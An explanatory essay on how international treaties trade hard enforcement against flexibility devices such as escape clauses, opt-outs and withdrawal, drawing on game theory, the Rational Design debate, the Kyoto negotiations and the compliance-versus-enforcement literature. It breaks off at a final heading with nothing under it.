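# Escape clauses and flexibility as the price of joining treaties with hard enforcement

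## Why a state may refuse a treaty that enforces itself

Under some treaties, a state that breaks its obligations faces serious consequences, such as trade penalties or the loss of voting rights. No state has to join a treaty, however, so strong penalties can drive away the states whose conduct the negotiators most want to change. Negotiators therefore often offer flexibility alongside the penalties by letting states suspend an obligation in an emergency, leave out one part of the treaty, start late, or quit. Each concession may bring in a reluctant state but may also weaken what that state has promised. Diplomats have faced this trade-off in treaties on trade, the ozone layer, war crimes and landmines. It also applies to a treaty to limit AI development, which would achieve little without the few states where most of that development happens.

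### Consent, ratification and staying out

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for joining treaties. A state takes on obligations only by consenting to them, and a treaty is void if one state obtained it from another by the unlawful threat or use of force.

States consent to most large treaties in two steps. First, a representative signs the text. If the treaty calls for ratification, the state is still free to stay out after signing. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, such a signature expresses only a willingness to continue the process. Meanwhile, the state must do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The second step is ratification, in which the state formally accepts the obligations, usually by giving a document to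 the depositary, the treaty's official keeper. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, explains that the gap between the steps gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass the laws it will need. The gap also gives domestic opponents a chance to stop the treaty. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

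A state is a party to a treaty, or a member, if it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Every other state is a nonparty. A treaty creates no obligation for a nonparty unless that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing, although a treaty rule can also bind nonparties if it becomes customary international law. Members can still put nonparties at a disadvantage, for instance by refusing to trade with them in the goods that the treaty covers (a nonparty measure).

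This freedom gives reluctant states considerable leverage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, included rules on seabed mining that industrialised countries disliked. According to the United Nations handbook, most of those countries would have stayed out of the convention as it stood. The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks in 1990, and in 1994 states adopted a further agreement to meet the objections, which members must read together with the original as a single text. A state that objects to a treaty's penalties can use the same leverage.

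### Why restraint needs a threat

Game theorists use a simple model, the prisoner's dilemma, to show why two states may break a promise that both want kept. Suppose that states A and B each decide every year whether to build a new weapon or hold back. The numbers below show how much each state values each result, with A's number first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
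| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by building. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 1 each, even if they have signed a promise to hold back, because the promise doesn't change these payoffs. Both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

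Repetition can change the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the same players meet repeatedly, each can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Suppose each state holds back until the other builds, and from then on builds every year. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back for good yields 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Cheating yields 4 once and then 1 in every later year, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when δ is 1/3 or more. If the first-year payoff from cheating rises from 4 to 5, the threshold rises to 1/2, so only states that care more about the future will keep the bargain.

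Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, use this threshold to measure how serious an "enforcement problem" is, meaning how strongly the members want to cheat. The threshold varies by subject. A violation that could bring a decisive lead needs far more deterrence than one that brings a small advantage and is quickly noticed.

Political scientists call the weight of later dealings the "shadow of the future", and a long shadow can delay agreement on a treaty. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then face the problem of enforcing it. The longer they expect a deal to last, the easier it is to enforce by threat of retaliation, but the more each state gains by holding out for better terms.

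Retaliation also punishes the state that retaliates, along with the cheater. In the example, a state that answers cheating by building gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year. When a treaty has many members, each is tempted to leave the punishing to others. Koremenos and colleagues argue more generally that sanctions which members must apply themselves will work only if those members have a reason to apply them.

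### Hard enforcement and automaticity

Treaty designers can try to fill this gap with hard enforcement, meaning penalties for breach that are written into the treaty. Suppose the treaty in the example imposes a penalty of c on any state that builds, and assume for now that violators are always caught. Building while the other state holds back then brings 4 − c. If c is greater than 1, holding back is the better choice even within a single year, so it is better even for a state that cares nothing about the future.

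How such a penalty comes about matters as much as its size. Automaticity is the degree to which a consequence follows from a finding or event without a further political decision. A library that charges a fee for every day a book is late has an automatic penalty. Expulsion from a tennis club for unpaid dues is not automatic if a committee must vote on it first. The member can plead hardship, ask friends for support, or threaten to leave and take others along, and the committee may decide not to act.

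Most treaties work more like the tennis club. Under the International Cocoa Agreement of 2001, the governing council can expel a member only after it finds a breach, decides that the breach significantly impairs the agreement, and passes a special vote. The rules in the United Nations' Vienna Convention, which apply where a treaty has none of its own, also let members choose whether to respond to a breach. After a serious breach of a treaty with many members, the other members may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A member especially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every member's position, any of them may suspend its own performance. A state that chooses any of these responses must first notify the others and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

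The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty from 1947 until the 1990s, mixed the two models. A panel judged whether a member had broken the rules. But as Koremenos and colleagues describe, GATT had no power to punish anyone and left the injured country to retaliate within set limits.

The severity of a treaty's penalties and how automatically they apply can vary separately. One treaty may threaten expulsion but require a vote that is never held, while another imposes a small fine for every breach. Designers can also make a penalty follow automatically from a finding of breach but let member governments vote on the finding, so a violator with allies may still escape punishment. A powerful state can expect to win many votes, or at least delay them, so it loses a major advantage if penalties apply without a vote.

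### What each added penalty costs

A penalty gives a state a reason to join a treaty because it makes every member's promise more believable, including its rivals' promises. It also gives the state a reason to refuse, because the state would face the penalty itself if a change in its circumstances led it to break its promise. We can use the same invented numbers to illustrate both effects.

Suppose that in an ordinary year state A gets a payoff of 3 if it joins the treaty and 1 if it stays out, a gain of 2 from joining. In one year out of ten, an emergency leads A to break the rule openly. That year it gains nothing from the treaty and incurs a penalty c. Its average yearly gain from joining is therefore 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × c, or 1.8 − 0.1c. This gain is 1.3 if the penalty is 5 and zero if the penalty is 18. If the penalty is above 18, A is better off staying out.

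Suppose that inspectors catch secret cheating only one time in twenty. In the example, cheating gains a state an extra 1, so the penalty must exceed 20 to deter it. But a penalty of 20 is already enough to keep out A, which means to comply but fears a genuine emergency. Better inspection would help, because a smaller penalty would then deter cheating. So would a clause that let a state suspend its obligation openly, with milder consequences than a cheat would face.

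Real governments cannot quantify these risks. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer lists what they do not know when they sign, including which other states will join, how those states will behave, and whether an international court will interpret the treaty against their interests. Automatic penalties make the last risk worse because they follow a mistaken or unwelcome ruling without any political decision.

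Helfer compares flexibility to insurance. A state that can revise, suspend or leave its commitments if the treaty turns out badly should be more willing to join and to accept demanding terms. But rights that are too easy to use invite abuse, and members who expect others to use them have less reason to invest in their own compliance. If the rights are too hard to use, states may not reach an agreement at all, or may commit widespread violations when compliance unexpectedly becomes more burdensome.

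### The kinds of flexibility

Treaty lawyers have many devices for relaxing a commitment. These devices differ in what they relax, how long they relax it, and whether one state can use them on its own.

| Device | What it relaxes | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | One or more obligations, under stated conditions or at a stated cost | For a time, often while an emergency lasts | The member that uses it, sometimes subject to review |
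| Opt-out | One obligation or power that the treaty lets members refuse | From the start, usually until the member gives it up | The joining state |
| Reservation | The legal effect of particular provisions on one state | Until the state withdraws it | The joining state, within the treaty's limits; others may object |
| Grace period | The starting date of an obligation | Until a date or event that the treaty names | The negotiators, in advance |
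| Adjustment | A technical detail or the level of an obligation, which it may also tighten | Until the next change | The members together, by a simplified procedure |
| Withdrawal clause | All of one member's obligations | For good, unless the state rejoins | The departing member, usually after notice |
| Expiry date | The whole treaty, for everyone | For good, unless members renew it | The negotiators at first, then the members |

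A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes a provision's effect on itself. Drafters can forbid reservations, and where they have said nothing, a state still may not make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. An opt-out is a choice already written into the treaty, so the other members know beforehand what they may lose. The 2000 UN convention against organised crime, for example, lets a state declare on joining that it does not accept compulsory arbitration or referral of disputes to the International Court of Justice. The convention calls this declaration a reservation, so the two can overlap. The United Nations handbook defends reservations in general on the ground that they let states join treaties they would otherwise stay out of.

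Adjustment procedures can reduce a member's freedom. An ordinary amendment usually binds only the members that accept it, which can leave members bound by different versions of the same treaty. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has a quicker procedure for administrative and technical changes to certain annexes and parts of its protocol. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change passes and normally takes effect for every member 180 days after the official notice of approval. An objection sends the matter to the full conference of members. A state that joins such a treaty accepts in advance that some of its duties may change without a new ratification.

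Koremenos and colleagues describe the escape clause as a way to isolate one member's special problem, such as a sudden surge of steel imports, while keeping the rules the same for everyone else. An expiry date, by contrast, opens the whole agreement to renegotiation. Agreements on commodities such as coffee and cocoa typically run for five to seven years, after which members must negotiate again.

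Negotiators can trade one form of flexibility for another. Helfer, drawing on earlier work by the lawyer Richard Bilder, notes that members have less need of special protections inside a treaty if it is short-lived or easy to leave. By the same logic, the longer a treaty binds and the harder it is to quit, the more a cautious government will probably want an escape clause, an opt-out or a late start before it ratifies.

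## Treaty design as a rational choice by states

If governments ask for more flexibility when a treaty binds them more tightly, that pattern should appear in the treaties they write. In 2001 the journal *International Organization* devoted a special issue, the Rational Design project, to looking for it. The organisers, the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, assumed that states design treaties and international organisations deliberately, to advance their own goals. On this view, treaties differ because the states that wrote them faced different problems.

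### Five dimensions of design

Koremenos and colleagues compare institutions, a term that for them includes treaties, along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join | The G7 is limited to rich countries, while the United Nations is open to nearly all states |
| Scope | Which issues the institution covers | A 1965 deal between the United States and Canada dealt only with trade in cars |
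| Centralization | Whether a single body carries out important tasks | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) collects and publishes its members' balance-of-payments figures |
| Control | How members make collective decisions | Larger economies have more votes in the IMF |
| Flexibility | How the rules cope with new circumstances | The Antarctic Treaty lets its members change the rules as they learn from experience |

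They call an escape clause a form of adaptive flexibility, and an expiry date, which reopens the whole agreement, a form of transformative flexibility.

Four kinds of problem are supposed to explain how states design treaties. The first is enforcement, or the temptation to cheat. The second is distribution, which arises when several deals would work but states prefer different ones. Canada and the United States, for example, may know how many salmon their fleets will catch and still disagree about each country's share. The third is the number of states involved and the differences in their size and power. The fourth is uncertainty. States may be unsure what others are doing, what others want, or what the "state of the world" is, meaning the consequences of their own and others' actions. For example, a state negotiating over the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea doesn't know how much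 oil lies there.

Koremenos and colleagues also assume that states value future cooperation enough to sustain a deal, that negotiating and running institutions is costly, and that states dislike risk. They then offer 16 conjectures, each linking one problem to one dimension. They chose the term "conjectures" because they adapted these claims loosely from existing game-theory results and did not derive them from a single model.

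### Conjectures about who joins

"The Rational Design of International Institutions" conjectures that "restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem." In a larger group, each member can more easily leave the effort to others. A small club that keeps its benefits to itself gives states a reason to accept the obligations of membership. Small groups also suffer less when they punish a cheater. If one member of a three-member treaty cheats, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. The argument applies only when outsiders can be excluded. An alliance can decline to defend a nonmember, but a treaty that protects the ozone layer protects everyone.

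Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that "restrictive membership increases with uncertainty about preferences," because a demanding entry requirement tests a state's intentions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) requires applicants to change important domestic economic rules, which a state that intends to cheat should be unwilling to do. Refusing to join also reveals a state's intentions. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states unwilling to give up nuclear weapons have generally stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty instead of signing and disobeying it.

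"Inclusive membership increases with the severity of the distribution problem." When only two states bargain, each may worry that the other is gaining more. Adding members reduces this rivalry and makes more trades possible, because a state that does badly against one partner can do well against another.

States can easily face both a strong temptation to cheat on a treaty and a dispute over who gets what, and the conjectures then recommend opposite membership rules. Koremenos and colleagues suggest using a second design dimension, for instance by keeping the group small and widening the treaty's scope so that members can compensate one another on other issues.

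### Conjectures about flexibility

"Flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world." As in Helfer's comparison with insurance, a state that can adjust the deal after a shock risks less by joining. This reasoning applies only when the expected gains are large enough. When uncertainty is high and the gains are small, cautious states will avoid rigid commitments.

"The Rational Design of International Institutions" conjectures that "flexibility increases with the severity of the distribution problem", meaning disagreement over which of several possible agreements to choose. Fearon's model showed that states bargain harder over terms that will last longer. Letting members reopen a deal lowers the stakes, because a state that accepts poor terms now can seek better ones later.

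"Flexibility decreases with number" of members, because each renegotiation takes longer in a larger group and gives more members a chance to hold out for concessions. Members may also stretch an escape clause beyond its purpose, and the temptation to do so grows with the size of the group. States accordingly renegotiate commodity agreements with about forty members much less often than monetary agreements within the G7. Large groups may prefer to have a central body monitor the use of an escape clause, or to give a body the power to adjust the terms. The number of members may have little effect on withdrawal clauses.

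### Results of the case studies

The special issue's eight studies covered the expansion of NATO, escape clauses in trade agreements, nineteenth-century trade talks, environmental treaties, commercial arbitration, European payments after the Second World War, the treatment of prisoners of war, and aviation. Each contributor tested only the conjectures that suited the case, for a total of 37 tests. In the concluding article, *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) report that nearly 70 percent of the findings were strongly positive and about 11 percent strongly negative. The rest were weakly positive or weakly negative.

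The flexibility conjectures were the best supported, with nine of ten tests in their favor. All five tests of the link between flexibility and uncertainty about the state of the world supported it. Rosendorff and Milner, for example, derived the link from a formal model of escape clauses.

But the conjecture that enforcement problems lead to restricted membership failed in all three of its tests. States rarely expel one another from treaties, so the threat of exclusion does little. In their environmental study, Mitchell and Keilbach identified a deeper problem. If German factories pollute a river that flows into the Netherlands, a treaty without Germany is useless to the Dutch, but Germany has little reason to join a treaty that consists mainly of sanctions because it knows it will be the target. The victims may have to pay the polluter, as the Netherlands did when it compensated France to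 reduce pollution of the Rhine. A treaty with hard enforcement faces the same problem whenever the states most tempted to cheat are also the ones whose conduct matters most.

Mitchell and Keilbach also found that states prefer specific and binding rules, rather than flexible ones, when each side's benefit depends on the other carrying out the exact terms. For example, a government that pays for cleaner water wants assurance that it will get it.

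### Duffield's objections

How much these results prove depends on how the contributors chose and measured their cases, and Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, found problems with both. Five of the eight studies dealt with economic issues. Two consisted mainly of formal models with little evidence, and three others did not examine the design of a negotiated institution. The study of arbitration, for instance, examined how companies choose among existing methods of settling disputes. By Duffield's count, at most two or three articles could test the framework systematically. Nine of the 16 conjectures came up in two or fewer studies.

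Many contributors also measured loosely, recording only whether a problem was present, although the conjectures concern degrees of uncertainty and severity. Diplomats are always uncertain about something, so a researcher who looks for uncertainty will find it. Duffield also noticed that the NATO study assumed different levels of uncertainty within a model, so its conclusion that uncertainty explains strict entry rules did not come from carefully examining evidence.

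His more fundamental complaint is that the framework leaves out states' interests and power, their existing institutions, and their ideas about how the world works. Koremenos and colleagues had defended omitting power. They argued that leaving out a cause distorts the results only if it is correlated with the remaining causes, and they saw no clear reason to expect that. Duffield replied that power affects how severe the problems are. In the weapons example above, a state that holds back while its rival builds gets 0. A weak state may lose far more in that position than a strong one, so the two do not face the same enforcement problem.

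Koremenos and Snidal (2003), in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time*, answered that they had deliberately limited the project to explicit and observable arrangements. This is a fair defence of its scope, but it doesn't make up for the thin testing. To address the problem of case selection, Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, introduced a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and coded each for the problems its members faced. Koremenos (2016) used the sample to test hypotheses about how treaty details help states cooperate.

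Wendt (2001), in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, also questioned whether the project had considered rival explanations. States may choose a design because they think it appropriate, and for human rights agreements that could mean rigid rules. Koremenos and colleagues replied that human rights agreements contain escape clauses more often than economic agreements do.

### Why the climate negotiators chose flexibility

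Even a well-measured correlation between uncertainty and flexibility does not show why states made their treaties flexible. Almost every negotiation involves some uncertainty and almost every treaty contains some flexibility, so the two will often appear together whatever the reason. In *Rational design in motion*, Thompson (2010) looked for the reasons in records of the climate talks between 1995 and 2001, government papers and interviews. If the conjecture is right, negotiators should have seen uncertainty as an obstacle, considered flexibility as a remedy, and bargained over its form. Thompson compared this account with two others: that powerful states imposed the design they liked, and that states facing high costs wanted easier terms.

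The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 mostly fits the conjecture. It committed industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5.2 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–12. Advisers in the United States and Britain had recommended flexible policies because the science and the costs were uncertain. The protocol set targets for five-year periods so that states could renegotiate them, and every delegation's proposal called for reviews based on the latest science. It also gave states what Thompson calls "means flexibility", a choice of ways to reach a fixed target. They could cut emissions at home, plant forests to absorb carbon, pay for reductions abroad, or buy credits from other industrialised countries.

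Cost explains only part of what states did. The European Union accepted the strictest target, an 8 percent cut, while arguing for limits on the cheaper ways of meeting it.

The motives changed after 1997. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if at least 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced 55 percent of that group's emissions. In March 2001 the United States, which produced 36.1 percent, made clear it would not ratify. That left 63.9 percent, so Russia, with 17.4 percent, could now block the treaty alone. In July, negotiators in Bonn let Russia count up to 17.6 million tons of carbon a year absorbed by managed forests toward its target. In Marrakesh a few months later, Russia threatened not to ratify and won an increase to 33 million tons. Japan and Canada also secured large allowances. Together, the concessions on forests and farmland reduced the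 average required cut from 5.2 percent to about 2 percent.

The European Union had opposed many of these changes, but it had little leverage because it had publicly committed to reaching an agreement. Thompson concludes that compliance costs and bargaining power explain the later changes better than the conjecture does. A researcher who looked only at the final texts would miss this, because they show continuing uncertainty and growing flexibility, as the conjecture predicts. The talks therefore support Duffield's view that the framework needs to include power. A defender could reply that Russia's allowance changed how much Russia had to do, and that the framework was never meant to explain this. But the same talks also left the use of foreign credits without a numerical limit, which is clearly a design feature.

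Uncertainty became a bargaining tool. Saudi Arabia, a major oil exporter, repeatedly asked for more study before negotiations began. A government that calls for flexibility because the future is unclear may simply want a less burdensome treaty.

Thompson presents his findings as a way to improve the theory. He also conjectures that members should want transformative flexibility when uncertainty affects them all alike, and adaptive flexibility when it affects some much more than others.

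### The influence of earlier agreements

Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) argue in *Design in Context* that theories of rational design overlook "institutional context", meaning whether the prospective partners already have agreements with one another. They reason that if states design treaties deliberately to make their promises credible, as these theories assume, a design that worked before should influence the terms of the next treaty. Two states with a long record of successful agreements may need fewer safeguards than two states without one that face the same uncertainty. A study that ignores this history could mistake an effect of the states' relationship for an effect of uncertainty.

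Koremenos and colleagues had already accepted that history constrains design. Germany and Japan, for example, have been unable to reverse the 1944–45 decision to deny them permanent seats on the UN Security Council. They had also argued that states act rationally when they copy a successful design or move an issue to a better institution. The countries that generate most patents took intellectual property to the WTO because it offered stronger enforcement than the existing UN agency. But if new, copied and inherited designs can all count as rational, researchers cannot use a treaty's text alone to show that the premise is wrong. They need evidence of what the negotiators considered and rejected.

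### Prediction and hindsight

The framework is most useful for predicting tendencies across many treaties. Other things being equal, states should seek more flexibility when they know less about how burdensome a treaty will become, and large groups should renegotiate less often than small ones. Researchers can test such claims on random samples of treaties.

The project is much less useful for predicting the design of a particular treaty. States might respond to a distribution problem with wider membership, broader scope or more flexibility, and Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say when states will choose one over another. They also set aside whether the chosen designs work. Some of the project's explanations came only after the evidence, including the account of why excluding a polluter fails. Koremenos and colleagues treat these explanations as exploratory until they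 fit further cases.

If a treaty has automatic penalties, governments that are unsure of their future costs will probably ask for a way to relax their obligations. Negotiators cannot use the framework to predict whether those governments will accept an escape clause or insist, as Russia did, on a weaker target.

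## Whether high compliance means that treaties ask for little

Russia found its Kyoto target easier to meet after it won a larger allowance for its forests. Any state that weakens a treaty before joining will have less trouble obeying it, so a good record of compliance may only show that the rules were easy. In the 1990s, lawyers and political scientists argued over how much of the high compliance with treaties was due to easy rules. If states comply because they feel bound by their promises, designers can leave out penalties that might deter states from joining. But if they comply because most treaties require little, a demanding treaty will probably need those penalties.

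### The managerial school

Members of the managerial school treat a breach as a problem for states to solve together, and see little use in punishment. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives three reasons to expect states to keep their promises. Officials are short of time, so they follow an existing rule instead of repeatedly weighing its advantages and disadvantages. States spend years negotiating treaties, which gives them a chance to fit the terms to their interests. Governments also accept that treaties bind them, as their care over the wording shows.

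Chayes and Chayes usually attribute a state's failure to comply to causes such as ambiguous treaty language or a lack of capacity, rather than to a decision to cheat. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent, for example, needs laws, inspectors and money to change what power companies and drivers do. Such changes also take years, so a state that is making progress may look like a violator in the meantime. The school recommends better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

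Two political scientists in the school, Oran Young and Ronald Mitchell, were equally doubtful about punishment. Young thought enforcement "not of much use in international society", and Mitchell pointed out that retaliation can hurt members that have complied all along.

Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty can survive a fair amount of noncompliance, much as American police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, but in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States protested for years but never seriously pursued withdrawal, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Supporters of enforcement can also cite this case, because the United States had made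 settling the issue a condition for progress on new arms agreements.

### The argument from selection

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) agreed that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had played little part in most treaties. But they denied that this made enforcement unimportant, and used a story about school orchestras to explain why.

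A school board member wants to defend cuts to music education. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both districts' orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky. To judge the effect of rehearsals by counting mistakes, she also has to account for the difficulty of the pieces.

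States choose which treaties to write, so the treaties that researchers can observe are not a random sample of those that states could have written.

1. States rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect members to keep breaking.
2. The more a treaty demands, the more a member can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to deter it.
3. States are often unwilling or unable to bear the costs of strong punishment, so most of their treaties demand little.
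4. High compliance with undemanding treaties therefore reveals little about how states would behave under demanding ones.
5. Further progress on arms, trade and pollution will require more demanding treaties, and almost certainly better enforcement.

The argument applies to treaties that restrict something each member would like to keep doing, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, accepts that punishment is irrelevant to rules such as those for handling emergencies at sea, because no state gains by being the only one to break them.

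A treaty's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, corresponds to the difficulty of the music. For a pollution treaty, depth is the gap between the emissions it permits and the emissions that would otherwise have occurred. Nobody can observe the second number, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions when states signed the treaty, or from the trend before that. They measure depth by what a treaty requires, whatever its members then do. Otherwise a demanding treaty that everyone ignored would count as shallow.

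### Why deeper cuts need longer punishment

Downs and colleagues support the second step with a model of two countries that tax each other's exports. Without a treaty, each charges a tariff of 100 percent. They face a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier weapons example, because both gain from equal cuts but each is tempted to cheat. If one cheats, both go back to the old tariffs for a fixed number of periods.

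Let T be what a country gains from the treaty in each period, and G the extra it gains by cheating for one period. As before, δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. A punishment of n periods costs the cheater T in each of them, so it deters cheating if

G ≤ T(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. A cheater punished for two periods then loses 0.95T + 0.9025T, or about 1.85T. If the punishment never ends, the loss is (0.95/0.05)T, or 19T. If G is larger than 19T, the threat of returning to the old tariffs cannot sustain the treaty.

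As tariff cuts deepen, G grows faster than T. For small cuts, the formulas in the article's appendix imply that doubling the cut roughly doubles T but quadruples G. Supporting a 5 percent cut requires two periods of punishment, and even endless punishment can't support a cut deeper than 37.19 percent.

These figures depend on payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose for illustration, so they don't show how far real countries could cut their tariffs. In general, the limit is lower when countries are less patient. If δ were 0.8, a cheater would lose only 4T from endless punishment. A penalty from outside the tariff deal, such as a fine, would raise the limit. Downs and colleagues care more about a punishment's size than its form. The cheater must lose at least as much as it gained, which may be more or less than the harm to the victim. The model assumes that each country notices cheating at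 once and always carries out its threat.

### Missiles, warships and oil tankers

If enforcement were unimportant, there should be many treaties under which states changed their behavior sharply without any threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues looked for them among US arms agreements since 1945 and found that many required little. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. But the United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles and improve the weapons they had. SALT II required significant cuts in launchers and bombers but still allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

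The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 is harder to explain. It cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that some deep treaties need little enforcement, but they doubt that START was as deep as it looks. They argue that it looks deep because it is compared with arms production under a Soviet system that soon ceased to exist. They add that nobody would measure the depth of the NATO alliance by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War.

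This defence is reasonable for START but weaker for the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles from Europe, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it collapsed. The defence could also make the theory impossible to disprove, because supporters could reclassify each deep, unenforced treaty as shallow once they knew what happened later.

Downs and colleagues expected selection to distort the record of violations less, because most cheating should occur under treaties that states are tempted to break. They considered the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships from 1923, the most ambitious arms agreement ever written and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Another of their examples, the battleship *Yamato*, is a poor one because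 Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty.

Ambiguity explains some of the compliance problems. The treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", so its members could dispute what Japan was allowed to build on its Pacific islands. But ambiguity cannot explain why governments understated the size of their ships. Inability to comply cannot explain the oversized cruisers either, because a country able to build them could have built smaller ones. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about or suspected.

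The managerial school often cited the rules on oil pollution from tankers, which Mitchell had studied closely, as a success. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge, but tankers discharged from three to more than thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied, despite the expense. Inspectors could check for these tanks far more easily than they could catch a ship dumping oil at sea, which fits the managerial school's emphasis on transparency. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Transparency and punishment changed together, so it is unclear from this case which did more to raise compliance.

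Downs and colleagues picked these cases as prominent exceptions to the managerial school's claims, not as typical examples. The cases refute the view that self-interested cheating hardly matters, but do not establish how common it is. Trade offers some further support, since governments made the WTO's procedure for retaliation more automatic when they agreed to deeper trade rules in the 1990s.

### The problem of the baseline

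Whether a treaty is deep depends on what would have happened without it, and different baselines can give opposite answers. A freeze on a growing arsenal looks shallow compared with the number of weapons at signing, but deep compared with the number the existing trend would have produced.

A baseline can also make a treaty look more effective than it was. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, notes that the former Soviet states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties in the 1990s because their economies had collapsed, which reduced pollution. If emissions at signing were the baseline, those treaties would appear to have achieved a great deal.

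For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch. Members reported nearly perfect compliance while whale populations crashed. Raustiala cites later evidence, however, that the Soviet Union falsified its catch figures and may have substantially exceeded its quotas.

Downs tried to measure the link between depth and enforcement across fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five contained no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. He and his colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the scores, where 1 would be a perfect match.

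This correlation does not directly test whether more demanding treaties come with stronger penalties, so it supports the 1996 argument less strongly than it seems to. Downs scored depth by how much states' behaviour had changed since signing, not by how much the treaty required. Two treaties with identical demands would therefore receive different scores if members obeyed only one of them. The correlation may mean that enforcement works, or that states enforce treaties they already want to obey.

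### Replies from the managerial school

Chayes and Chayes wrote that nobody could verify the general level of compliance, and asked how a researcher would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treated the tendency to comply as a working assumption, useful because it directs attention to practical remedies. This answers the charge that they misread statistics, but it also means that the record of compliance cannot support their case against penalties.

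Chayes and Chayes also accepted much of what Downs and colleagues would later say about selection. They wrote that if members keep breaking a treaty, the original bargain probably failed to reflect their interests. They recognised that important states may reject strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, and that negotiators may settle for looser ones. They differ from Downs and colleagues mainly in arguing that states can start with modest obligations and add to them as they gain experience, and that states' views of their own interests may change in the process. For example, European and North American states agreed only to cooperate on air pollution in 1979, then added limits on sulphur emissions in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

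Downs compared two groups among his fifty agreements. Fourteen began with wide membership, soft commitments, near-unanimous voting and no coercion. Seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted other states. The median agreement in the soft group achieved significantly less than the median in the strict group, even after he allowed for the number of members, and nearly a third of the soft agreements achieved nothing. Membership of the seven strict agreements grew by an average of 308 percent.

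The comparison is evidence against a general rule that designers should start with soft terms. But it covers only 21 agreements, and an agreement with few members can grow by 308 percent and still be fairly small. The selection effect may also apply here, with keener cooperators founding the strict agreements.

Downs also doubts that ambiguity and incapacity are always accidental. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they could not agree on it, and governments decide how much money and staff to commit to carrying out a treaty. He adds that the rarity of punishment proves little, because states don't have to carry out a threat if it deters violations.

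Downs and colleagues admit that new technology, changing prices, political transitions and new ideas have produced more cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They still prefer to study enforcement because policymakers know more about how to use it. They argue that penalties are weak because politicians expect that they will sometimes want to break trade rules themselves, for instance to satisfy an industry during a recession. Politicians therefore set penalties high enough to discourage constant cheating but low enough to accept when necessary.

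### Screening and constraint at the IMF

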